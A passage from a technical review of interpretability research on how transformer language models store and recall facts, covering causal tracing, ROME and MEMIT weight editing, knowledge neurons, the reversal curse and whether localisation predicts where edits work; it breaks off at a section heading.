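To test whether feed-forward layers at the early site do more than pass information along, the researchers severed them. They restored the clean vector at some layer of the last subject token, as before, but held the feed-forward outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. If the restored vector already contains what the model needs, this should make little difference. The indirect effect vanished for vectors from the lowest layers but hardly changed for vectors from higher layers. So somewhere in between, feed-forward layers turn a representation of the name into one from which the model can get the answer. Severing the attention layers instead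 produced no such contrast. The held feed-forward outputs come from a scrambled name, so they may push the model towards a wrong answer as well as withhold the right one, but the same is true of the held attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, on the same prompts. The results were scattered and did not single out the last subject token or the middle layers. Causal tracing gave similar maps for GPT-J, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and smaller versions of GPT-2, although the peak layers differed.

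Some prompts depart from the averages. For a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". When GPT-2 XL completed a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, it seemed to rely mainly on "Madame". That looks more like a guess from a French title than a recalled fact, yet restoring the vectors at "Madame" had the same kind of strong effect as restoring them at the end of a name. For another prompt, the model seemed to guess that a musician played the piano because the prompt contained "performing", and no feed-forward window within the name was decisive. These are single examples, but they suggest that the effect of a shortcut can appear at the subject or elsewhere, depending on which word triggers it.

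Meng and colleagues proposed, based on the averages, that each middle feed-forward layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of that subject, and that attention in later layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well.

### Editing a layer as a linear memory

They then tried to change facts by changing weights. They treated W_out, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, as a linear memory, meaning that multiplying a stored key by the matrix gives its stored value. The key for the Space Needle is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of its name (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and the value is the layer's whole output at that token. A fact is then a pattern over all the neurons in the layer. This differs from the single-neuron view,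 where a key was one neuron's input weights.

Put the keys stored so far into the columns of a matrix K and their values into the columns of V. The derivation assumes that training has made W (short for W_out) the best fit, the matrix with the smallest total squared difference between WK and V. Such a matrix satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

An edit adds one new pair, k\* and v\*. The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. The standard technique for such constraints, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term:

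Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Λ is a vector yet to be determined. Subtracting the old equation from the new one, and writing C for K Kᵀ, gives

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

and the condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The change to W is a rank-one matrix, so it moves the output for every key along the single direction Λ, by a distance that depends on the key. This is why the method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing. Nobody has a list of the keys that a model stored in training, so the researchers estimated C from neuron activations on Wikipedia text.

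A two-dimensional case shows what such an edit does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key comes out unchanged, and suppose we want the key (1, 0) to give the new value (0, 1). The layer currently gives (1, 0), and the denominator is 1, so

Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

The change to W is Λ times the row (1, 0), which is a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives an edited matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

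This matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended, and leaves the output for the key (0, 1) unchanged. But it also unintentionally changes the output for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). That key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 times Λ. In this example, only keys at right angles to the edited key keep their old outputs.

With the matrix C, the edit disturbs common keys less and rare keys more. Suppose the two neurons tend to be active together, so C has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The same edit then changes the output for (0.6, 0.8) by only 0.2 times Λ, to (0.4, 1). It now also changes the output for (0, 1), an unusual key for such a layer, to (0.5, 0.5).

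For a real edit, the researchers averaged the key over 50 random text snippets ending in the subject's name. They used gradient descent to find v\*, a layer output that would make the new answer probable without much changing how the model continues a phrase such as "Space Needle is a".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they built for the purpose. In GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time, the false answer became more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, which an edit should leave alone, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Editing knowledge neurons made the false answer more probable in only 28.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 22.2% in the unedited model. This supports the layer view, although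 Dai and colleagues developed their neuron method for BERT.

The edits also affect related text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about his work with a fellow physician and credited him with the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. However, an edit works in only one direction. Moving the Space Needle to Paris does not change the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, so the edit changes an association from a name to an attribute.

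Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation of causal tracing. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where tracing locates a fact are often not the best ones to edit. A successful edit is also weak evidence that pretraining stored the old fact in the edited layer, because gradient descent chooses v\* to make the model give the new answer, and a strong enough addition could override a fact stored elsewhere.

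### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to change thousands together. MEMIT spreads each change over a band of layers, and the researchers used the severing test to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28. For each fact, MEMIT first computes the vector that the last subject token should have after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continues up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

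MEMIT also drops the demand that each new fact come out exactly. It adds the new keys K₁ and values M₁ to the same least-squares problem as the old ones, and the change to a layer's matrix becomes

Δ = (M₁ − W K₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is an estimate of C, scaled to set how much the old facts count. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, the key (1, 0) now gives (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. The bystander (0.6, 0.8) moves only half as far as before, to (0.3, 1.1). Later layers can make up some of the shortfall in the new fact.

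The table shows results for GPT-J on CounterFact. The row for a single ROME edit comes from the earlier paper, which used a different sample of facts.

| Method and number of edits | New answer ahead, original wording | New answer ahead, other wordings | True answer ahead, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| ROME, 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
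| MEMIT, 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

After 10,000 ROME edits, the model does no better than chance on any of the three measures. MEMIT largely avoids this, but scores for similar subjects still fall by about ten points. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact after another and found the same kind of damage, with scores for similar subjects declining continuously as edits accumulated. The model did forget almost three times fewer earlier edits with MEMIT than with ROME. Overlapping keys would produce this kind of damage. The damage is a practical problem for anyone who wants to remove a stereotype about one group without changing what the model knows about similar groups.

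### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Causal tracing does not explain how information moves from the early site to the late one. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed three steps. First, early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token. Attention then passes the relation to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that last token extract the attribute the relation specifies. This account gives attention a much larger role than the earlier key-value study, which Geva also led.

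The team tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts it had answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". To find the layers in which information reaches the last token, they blocked that token's attention to chosen positions across nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. A drop in the answer's probability means that important information was passing from those positions to the last token in those layers.

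Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last token thus receives the relation before the subject, whichever comes first in the prompt. This method would miss any information that reached the last token in layers below the blocked window.

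When the subject comes first in a prompt, enrichment can't depend on the question that follows, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "Needle" is the same whether that question is about the city, the height or the architect. If the early layers retrieve facts at that token, they have to retrieve many kinds.

Geva and colleagues measured this with the logit lens. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the last subject position and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. When they set the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers at that position to zero, the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. This result extends the lookup to layers below the middle ones that Meng and colleagues had emphasised.

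The measure counts words related to a name, which are not necessarily facts about it. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment seems to add any words associated with a name, whether or not the association is factual. If an actor's name tends to appear with favourable reviews in the training text, the same layers could add that association, although the study didn't test this.

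To study extraction, the team checked whether the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer matched for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent token.

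Some attention heads also seem to contain facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the team found a head whose own weights mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. About 150 heads in GPT-2 XL had such mappings, and the most active ones had hundreds. This counts against the view that only feed-forward layers store facts, and editing those layers may therefore leave part of an association in place.

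### A lookup table for athletes

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out neuron by neuron how a band of layers looks up facts. They studied a single task, in which Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls which sport each of about 1,500 athletes plays, out of baseball, basketball and American football.

For two-token names, the team reduced the lookup to a few parts. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then turn the sum of the two names into a new vector, and a linear function of that vector gives the sport. This simplified model gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

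Once the two names are added together, some neurons must respond to combinations of names. If each first name and each surname only contributed its own basketball score, the scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A model that recognised both players would then also classify at least one of the other two as a basketball player.

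Two results count against the simplest possibility, which is that a neuron becomes active only if the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan, and then adds everything the model knows about him. First, accuracy dropped when the team blocked the paths between the layers, which would not need each other's results if neurons worked this way. Second, the team tested nine facts about Jordan and found almost no correlation between the neurons that mattered for one fact and those that mattered for another, except for two facts whose answers were both years. The same neurons should have mattered for all nine. The second result seems to conflict with the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, where turning down one neuron impaired recall of many facts about a person, but those experiments used a different model and a much harsher intervention.

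The team also considered a process like hashing, in which the first few layers would scramble each name into an almost unique code and later layers would look up the sport under that code. If so, probes should not be able to read the sport from the vectors while the layers are still scrambling. But probes could already partly read it from the early layers, and they improved fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. The layers may still do some hashing, since the feed-forward outputs went 60% to 70% of the way towards removing the additive structure of the names. The team admitted that this partial version is very hard to refute.

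One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, did have a recognisable role. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete in about 89% of pairs. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on ordinary text it also responded to cricket, to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

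The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed, and they attributed much of the difficulty to the task. No rule connects "Tim Duncan" with basketball or "George Brett" with baseball, so the model has to memorise each pair separately. Unlike a computation that follows a rule, a lookup table need not have intermediate results that a researcher can look for, and training can spread its entries over the neurons in any way that gives the right outputs. They recommended treating the early layers as a black box that converts names into useful vectors, and studying those vectors instead. They may also have had too little data, with 1,500 facts to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each.

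They also suspected that the model relies slightly on general patterns, such as a link between a name's cultural origin and the sports people with such names tend to play. If so, the same few layers would contain both the fact about an athlete and a shortcut to the same answer, and neither could be read from single neurons.

### What later work has confirmed

The general outline has held up well. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as canonical: information about the subject accumulates at the last token of its name, and attention carries the relation onward and retrieves the object from feed-forward layers. The paper adds that later studies found several mechanisms whose contributions sum to the answer. Other studies isolated the relation at the last token and transplanted it into a different prompt, which is consistent with the model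 handling the relation separately from the subject.

Some of the best new evidence for an early lookup comes from vision-language models. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 of these models factual questions about things in pictures, and asked their text models the same questions in words. They kept only the cases in which the vision-language model had correctly identified the thing in the picture, but 11 of the 14 still did worse than their text models. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its text model.

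An early lookup would explain this. In three LLaVA models, probes could not reliably identify the pictured object until the middle to late layers, which come after the lookup layers. Venhoff and colleagues tested the explanation by copying early feed-forward outputs from the text models into the LLaVA models, using questions that only the text models had answered correctly. This repaired 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. Most of the errors remained, but the result is impressive because the older account predicted which outputs were missing.

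The same researchers used a faster, gradient-based method related to causal tracing and found both the early and the late site in all the text models they examined. Their early site included attention as well as feed-forward layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early attention matters more than early feed-forward layers in Qwen-based models.

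The idea that these layers form an unbroken band has less support. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* tested it on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers first froze the vectors at Merkel's name from a given layer onward to find the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. For most facts, that layer was in the early to middle part of the model, as the older work would predict.

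They then allowed only some of the layers up to that point to process Merkel's name, and gave the others vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The model could often skip layers and still answer "German", but it usually needed more than one, which counts against the conjecture that any one middle layer could hold a fact. In the paper's illustration, the search keeps layer 4 and then jumps to layer 8. Each layer in this experiment includes its attention part, so the result does not show how much the feed-forward part contributes.

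The alternative sets of layers were deeper and longer than the set the model normally uses, so disabling the normal set may not be enough to remove an association.

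## The case that feed-forward layers hold word patterns, not facts

Supporters of the single-neuron view and the layer view both assume that feed-forward weights contain facts, and disagree mainly about how many neurons a fact takes up. Sceptics accept most of the experiments but reject this assumption. They think feed-forward layers store patterns of which words go together, and that the whole model combines many of these patterns to produce "Dublin" as the capital of Ireland. On this view, nothing in the weights corresponds to that fact.

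The disagreement matters when someone edits a model, because changing a fact should also change what follows from it. If an edit changed the stored capital of Canada to Rome, the model should also continue "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". An edit that only linked the words "capital of Canada" to the word "Rome" would not have that effect.

### A neuron for plurals

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons to study grammar. English allows "those horses" but not "that horses". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in one word ("this", "that", "these" or "those"), hid that word and used integrated gradients to find the BERT neurons behind the correct choice.

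One neuron in layer 9 qualified as a knowledge neuron for every noun combined with "these" or "those" and for no noun combined with "this" or "that". Another, in layer 10, qualified for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", but for none with "these" or "those". The split was less clean when BERT had to predict the noun instead ("that store" or "that stores"). There, the search found more than 20 neurons for the singular alone.

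The neurons for grammar and the neurons for facts were also both mostly in BERT's top layers, and the average number of neurons per kind of grammatical sentence was within the range for factual relations. Niu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism handles both. That is possible, but shared layers are weak evidence for it. The method scores neurons at the blank, where the answer has to appear, so it may favour late layers whatever the task. A layer with 3,072 neurons also has room for both grammar and facts.

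Setting the plural neuron to zero made "two", "several" and "various" less probable, although the search for the neuron had not used these words, and it made most singular words more probable. This suggests that the neuron relates to grammatical number in general. But "scattered" also became less probable, and that word appears mostly with plural nouns even though grammar permits "scattered rioting". The probabilities of "all", "unique" and a few other words also shifted in line with the nouns they usually accompany, though by less. Niu and colleagues conclude that only word co-occurrence fully explains the pattern. Zeroing this one neuron therefore weakens both a rule that always holds and a tendency that sometimes fails.

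But suppression rarely changed BERT's choice between singular and plural. Its accuracy on the main set of sentences fell from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop in the four sets tested. Large relative changes in probability can leave a choice unchanged. In one comparison, an edit made "this" about four times as probable and cut the probability of "these" by more than half. If "these" had started at 0.10 and "this" at 0.005, they would have ended at about 0.045 and 0.021, with "these" still more probable.

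Niu and colleagues cite another team's tests of editing facts through knowledge neurons in GPT-J and T5-XL. The edits produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues infer that information is concentrated in these neurons, but that the rest of the model determines the final answer.

These low rates are evidence against the claim that about four neurons hold an entire fact. They are weaker evidence against the idea that feed-forward layers hold facts at all, because other neurons could compensate for the ones a researcher changes. The same is true of a result in the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), where removing most of the feed-forward neurons studied did not significantly change a model's predictions. The lecture presents this result as contradicting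 the idea that most knowledge is located in these neurons. But if each prediction depends on a small share of the neurons, a model could lose most of the others without much effect.

### Symmetry and synonyms

Rank-one edits change a whole layer's response to a subject and almost always succeed on the edited statement, so they are a better test of whether editing changes a fact. Niu and colleagues checked for two kinds of consequence from these edits. To test symmetry, they edited a statement such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" to end in "Italy", then gave the model "The capital of Italy is" and checked whether "Ottawa" was now more probable than "Rome". They also ran the test in the other direction. To test synonyms, they changed a person's field of work, such as from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model now ranked "linguist" above "philosopher" as the person's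 occupation.

| What the researchers edited and then tested | GPT-2 XL, edited statement | GPT-2 XL, consequence | LLaMA-2 7B, edited statement | LLaMA-2 7B, consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's country, then country's capital | 96.37% | 23.71% | 100% | 33.40% |
| Country's capital, then city's country | 99.79% | 25.17% | 100% | 33.64% |
| Field of work, then occupation | 99.82% | 52.35% | 100% | 58.36% |

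In another example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which are associations between words that people can often interpret but that do not correspond to facts or grammatical rules. They take their standard for knowledge from philosophy, by which someone who knows a fact should be able to replace a term with an equivalent one and still get a true statement.

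A neuron that links the words "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" would qualify as a knowledge neuron. To qualify, a neuron has to matter across several phrasings of a fact. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that such a neuron encodes the fact, since what it encodes cannot be tied to one string of words. However, the phrasings vary the wording of the relation and keep the names, so "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital is" both contain "Ireland".

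The layer view would also predict some of the failures. A rank-one edit changes the output for one key, computed from the subject's name, and "tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache". The grammar version of the test is harder to defend. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", then counted it as a weakness that sentences about pilots kept their plural verbs. In tests on facts, researchers count it as a success when an edit does not change the output for other subjects.

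### What a failed reversal shows

The symmetry results are the more serious problem for the layer view, but the model could still be storing facts. It may store "Ireland to Dublin" and "Dublin to Ireland" separately, in which case editing one would not change the other. The reversal curse gives some reason to expect this, since language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to answer questions that start from B.

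In a larger test, *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared nine editing methods on five models and confirmed that edits rarely reverse. In one example, the researchers changed the country whose capital is Paris from France to England, then asked for the capital of England. With AlphaEdit, a newer method that changes weights, LLaMA-3 8B recalled 98.45% of the edited facts in the original direction and 0.88% in reverse. With a method that puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, the same model recalled 51.78% in reverse. So the model can often reverse a fact in its prompt, and the weight edit seems to have added the fact in only one direction.

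*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) uses a simplified model to show mathematically how a model can store forward facts yet be unable to answer in reverse. Forward facts occupy one block of a weight matrix and reverse facts another, and training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block at zero. The matrix belongs to attention, so the result shows that storage can be one-directional, but not that feed-forward layers work this way.

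A model that passes a symmetry test may still store a fact and its reverse separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models whose training had largely eliminated the reversal curse. In their feed-forward layers, the vector for a fact was still far from the vector for its reverse, which suggests that the models had learned the two directions separately. Failing the test also does not prove that a model has stored nothing.

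Feed-forward edits do sometimes carry over to the reversed fact. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who the father and mother were, which a model could work out from the other relations. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but those trained with too little weight decay, a penalty on large weights, failed on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models got almost all of the missing facts right.

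The successful models had a particular structure in their middle layers. For a relation r, a single matrix M could score whether a subject and an object belonged together:

score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

The score for a relation between two people is sᵀ M o, where s and o are the model's internal vectors for them and M is the relation's matrix. Because sᵀ M o equals oᵀ Mᵀ s, flipping M across its diagonal gives scores for the reverse relation. The flipped matrix for "husband" identified wives with high accuracy in a successful model, but not in one that had failed.

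Kim and colleagues then edited models to name a new husband for a woman, training only the output matrix of one feed-forward layer. The edit worked in both kinds of model. The successful model usually also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father to match, but in the failed model almost none of these consequences followed. So the outcome of a symmetry test depends on how the whole model represents relations, and a feed-forward edit can change a fact together with its consequences if the model has the right structure.

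This result also supports part of the sceptics' case. Kim and colleagues suspect that the structure is in the attention heads, and Niu and colleagues had argued that researchers should look beyond feed-forward weights. It is unknown whether large models trained on ordinary text have anything similar, because the models tested were all small and learned from clean, invented data.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a practical remedy that fits the two-entry explanation. The method edits the same statement twice, once with a key computed from each side, so that the model can recall the new fact when questioned from either direction. The paper covers diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text.

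### Influence without storage

In a study of GPT-2 Small, Balogh argues that researchers have mistaken influence for storage when identifying knowledge neurons. A neuron influences an answer if changing the neuron changes the answer's probability. It stores part of the answer only if its own weights contain some of the link between subject and answer. Integrated gradients measures influence, so in Balogh's view a neuron can score highly without storing any of the answer.

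His evidence comes from the last of the model's 12 feed-forward layers, where he had identified 27 neurons, out of 3,072, that seem to reflect or affect how the layer adjusts a prediction. Seven of them, taken from a companion paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), are active on most tokens and tend to become inactive when the text becomes hard to predict. The layer raised the probability of the correct next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven was active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all of them were. Of the other 20 neurons, five push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", ten mostly suppress unsuitable words, and five respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

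Balogh then applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons for a prompt belonged to his set of 27, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, which had answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". If the method were finding neurons that stored particular facts, its selection should have varied much more from prompt to prompt.

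Balogh acknowledges that random choice is too easy a comparison, because the method selects influential neurons and his 27 are influential. The figure of 7.3 also means that almost 13 neurons per prompt are outside the fixed set, and some of those could be specific to a fact. Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons in BERT. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts.

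Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, and raised it for 17 of the 20 prompts. In BERT, zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons had lowered the probability. Balogh attributes the difference to the neurons in GPT-2 Small pushing towards common words, so that removing them lets through an answer already in the residual stream. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model favoured "moon" before the last feed-forward layer added anything.

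The rise in the answer's probability is odd, though, because removing a neuron with a high positive score on its own would lower it. Either the ranking must have included neurons with large negative scores, or removing 20 neurons together must have a different effect from removing them one at a time. In the second case, we could learn little from the experiment about what each neuron does.

Another experiment supports the claim that this layer does not look up facts. Balogh added up the outputs of the layer's remaining neurons on 160 factual prompts and checked which words they favoured. The correct answer was among the top ten for only 18 prompts. The word "second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", where the context leaves few possibilities, but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for the capital of France, compared with fifth in the full model. Copying the activations of the top-scoring neurons from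 one country's prompt to another's also failed to transfer the capital in all five attempts, though Balogh considers five too few to prove much. With entity cells, by contrast, activating a single early neuron often brought back facts about a person.

This evidence comes from one layer of a 124-million-parameter model. Balogh found no comparable set of neurons in the other 11 layers, and he accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers. *ACE* (2025) also found weak signs of fact retrieval in the final layers of the much larger Qwen3-8B, and concluded that those layers mainly produce the output. Under the layer view, facts are not stored in the final layers anyway. Balogh still extends his conclusion to rank-one editing, arguing that such edits change routing decisions, not stored facts. His experiments do not test this, because rank-one edits work best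 in the middle layers and at the subject's name, several steps before the point he studied.

### Arithmetic neurons across formats

If feed-forward neurons respond only to particular words, their role should change when the same content appears in a very different form. Arithmetic is a convenient test because a symbolic sum, a word problem and a line of Python code can express the same calculation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) described language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and together promote the right number. One neuron in layer 30, for example, promotes "5", "05" and "005", and several unrelated numbers such as "948".

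Naganna and colleagues identified the most important neurons for each of the three formats in the later layers of Llama-3 models, then selected those common to all three. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, keeping about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and averaging out the other late feed-forward neurons preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Removing the shared neurons damaged performance badly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Copying the shared neurons' activations between formats repaired nearly all failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications.

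The neurons behaved less uniformly than this suggests. Naganna and colleagues labelled each shared neuron with the kinds of pattern it followed, such as results within a certain range or with certain digits. On average, only 30.6% had exactly the same labels in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. This is a strict measure, because a neuron can have several labels and one difference counts as a mismatch. Between any two formats, the average overlap in labels was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

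So these neurons do not depend on one way of writing a problem, which counts against a narrow version of the word-pattern view but not against a broader one. For addition, the most common labels described the result rather than the numbers being added, and the result was the same single token in every format. A neuron that promotes numbers containing a 5 could therefore work across formats and still encode a pattern in output tokens.

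Balogh's distinction between influence and storage also applies to the repairs. In Llama-3-8B, the copied neurons came from layer 16 upwards, and by layer 19 a simple classifier could recover the correct result from the residual stream in more than half of cases. Some of the copied neurons may therefore have passed on a result that the model had already computed.

Results on arithmetic may also not apply to factual recall. A model that has learned to add can use the same procedure in every format, but it has to memorize that Ireland's capital is Dublin because no procedure can derive it.

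## Whether finding a fact's place tells you where to edit it

Meng and colleagues assumed that editing a fact works better in the layers where the model stores it, so they chose layers for their rank-one edits using causal tracing results averaged over many facts. However, results for individual facts can differ from the average. In GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9 (counting the first layer as 1), but tracing identifies layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 for many individual facts. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

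### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

The team took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly. For each one, they traced the feed-forward outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and scored each layer by its largest effect at any token. They made a separate rank-one edit at each of nine layers ranging from the first to the last, and checked whether edits worked better where the tracing effect was larger.

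Both measures are fractions of the largest possible change:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_clean − P_noised)

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The tracing effect uses the probability of the true answer, and the rewrite score uses the probability of the new, false one. In the earlier "Seattle" example, the restored vector recovered 0.30 of the 0.50 probability lost to noise, so the tracing effect is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.91 has a rewrite score of 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9.

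At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages make the result look clearer than it is. Rank-one edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tried except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than failure at the last layer, and tracing could have added at most 5.3 points. The scores on reworded prompts are more informative because the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of their variance, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added just 2.4 points. It was no more useful when the analysis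 was limited to the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

Tracing measures how the model recovers a true fact, so inserting a false one may be the wrong task. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows the largest increase in explained variance in rewrite scores that tracing gave with any of these methods.

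| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model answer as it does when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer improbable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer probable although noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

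Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and has little practical use. Even for that problem, always picking an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the trace. The low figure for erasure matters more to anyone who wants to remove something from a model. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for a localisation method that sets vectors to zero.

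### Why a trace might not predict an edit

One explanation is that tracing finds where information passes through the model, which may not be where it is stored. Hase and colleagues lean towards a version of this. They think tracing shows which vectors carry a fact while the model runs, and that where to edit is a separate question. They still credit tracing with identifying the right token, which is the last one in the subject's name.

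An edit might also override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose the middle layers add 3 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes another layer add 5 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but the weights that produced "Seattle" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues put the idea this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this idea surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and they left it for others to test.

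Success on the edited statement may also be a poor test of storage. When an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at layer 6 is almost no evidence that the fact is stored there. This problem affects many older papers that located a behaviour, changed the component they had found, and treated the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation of the location.

These explanations could all be true at once. The override explanation has the advantage of making a prediction. If the old fact survives an edit, it should show up when someone asks about it in a different format, or come back after a little retraining.

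### Aiming at the lookup layers

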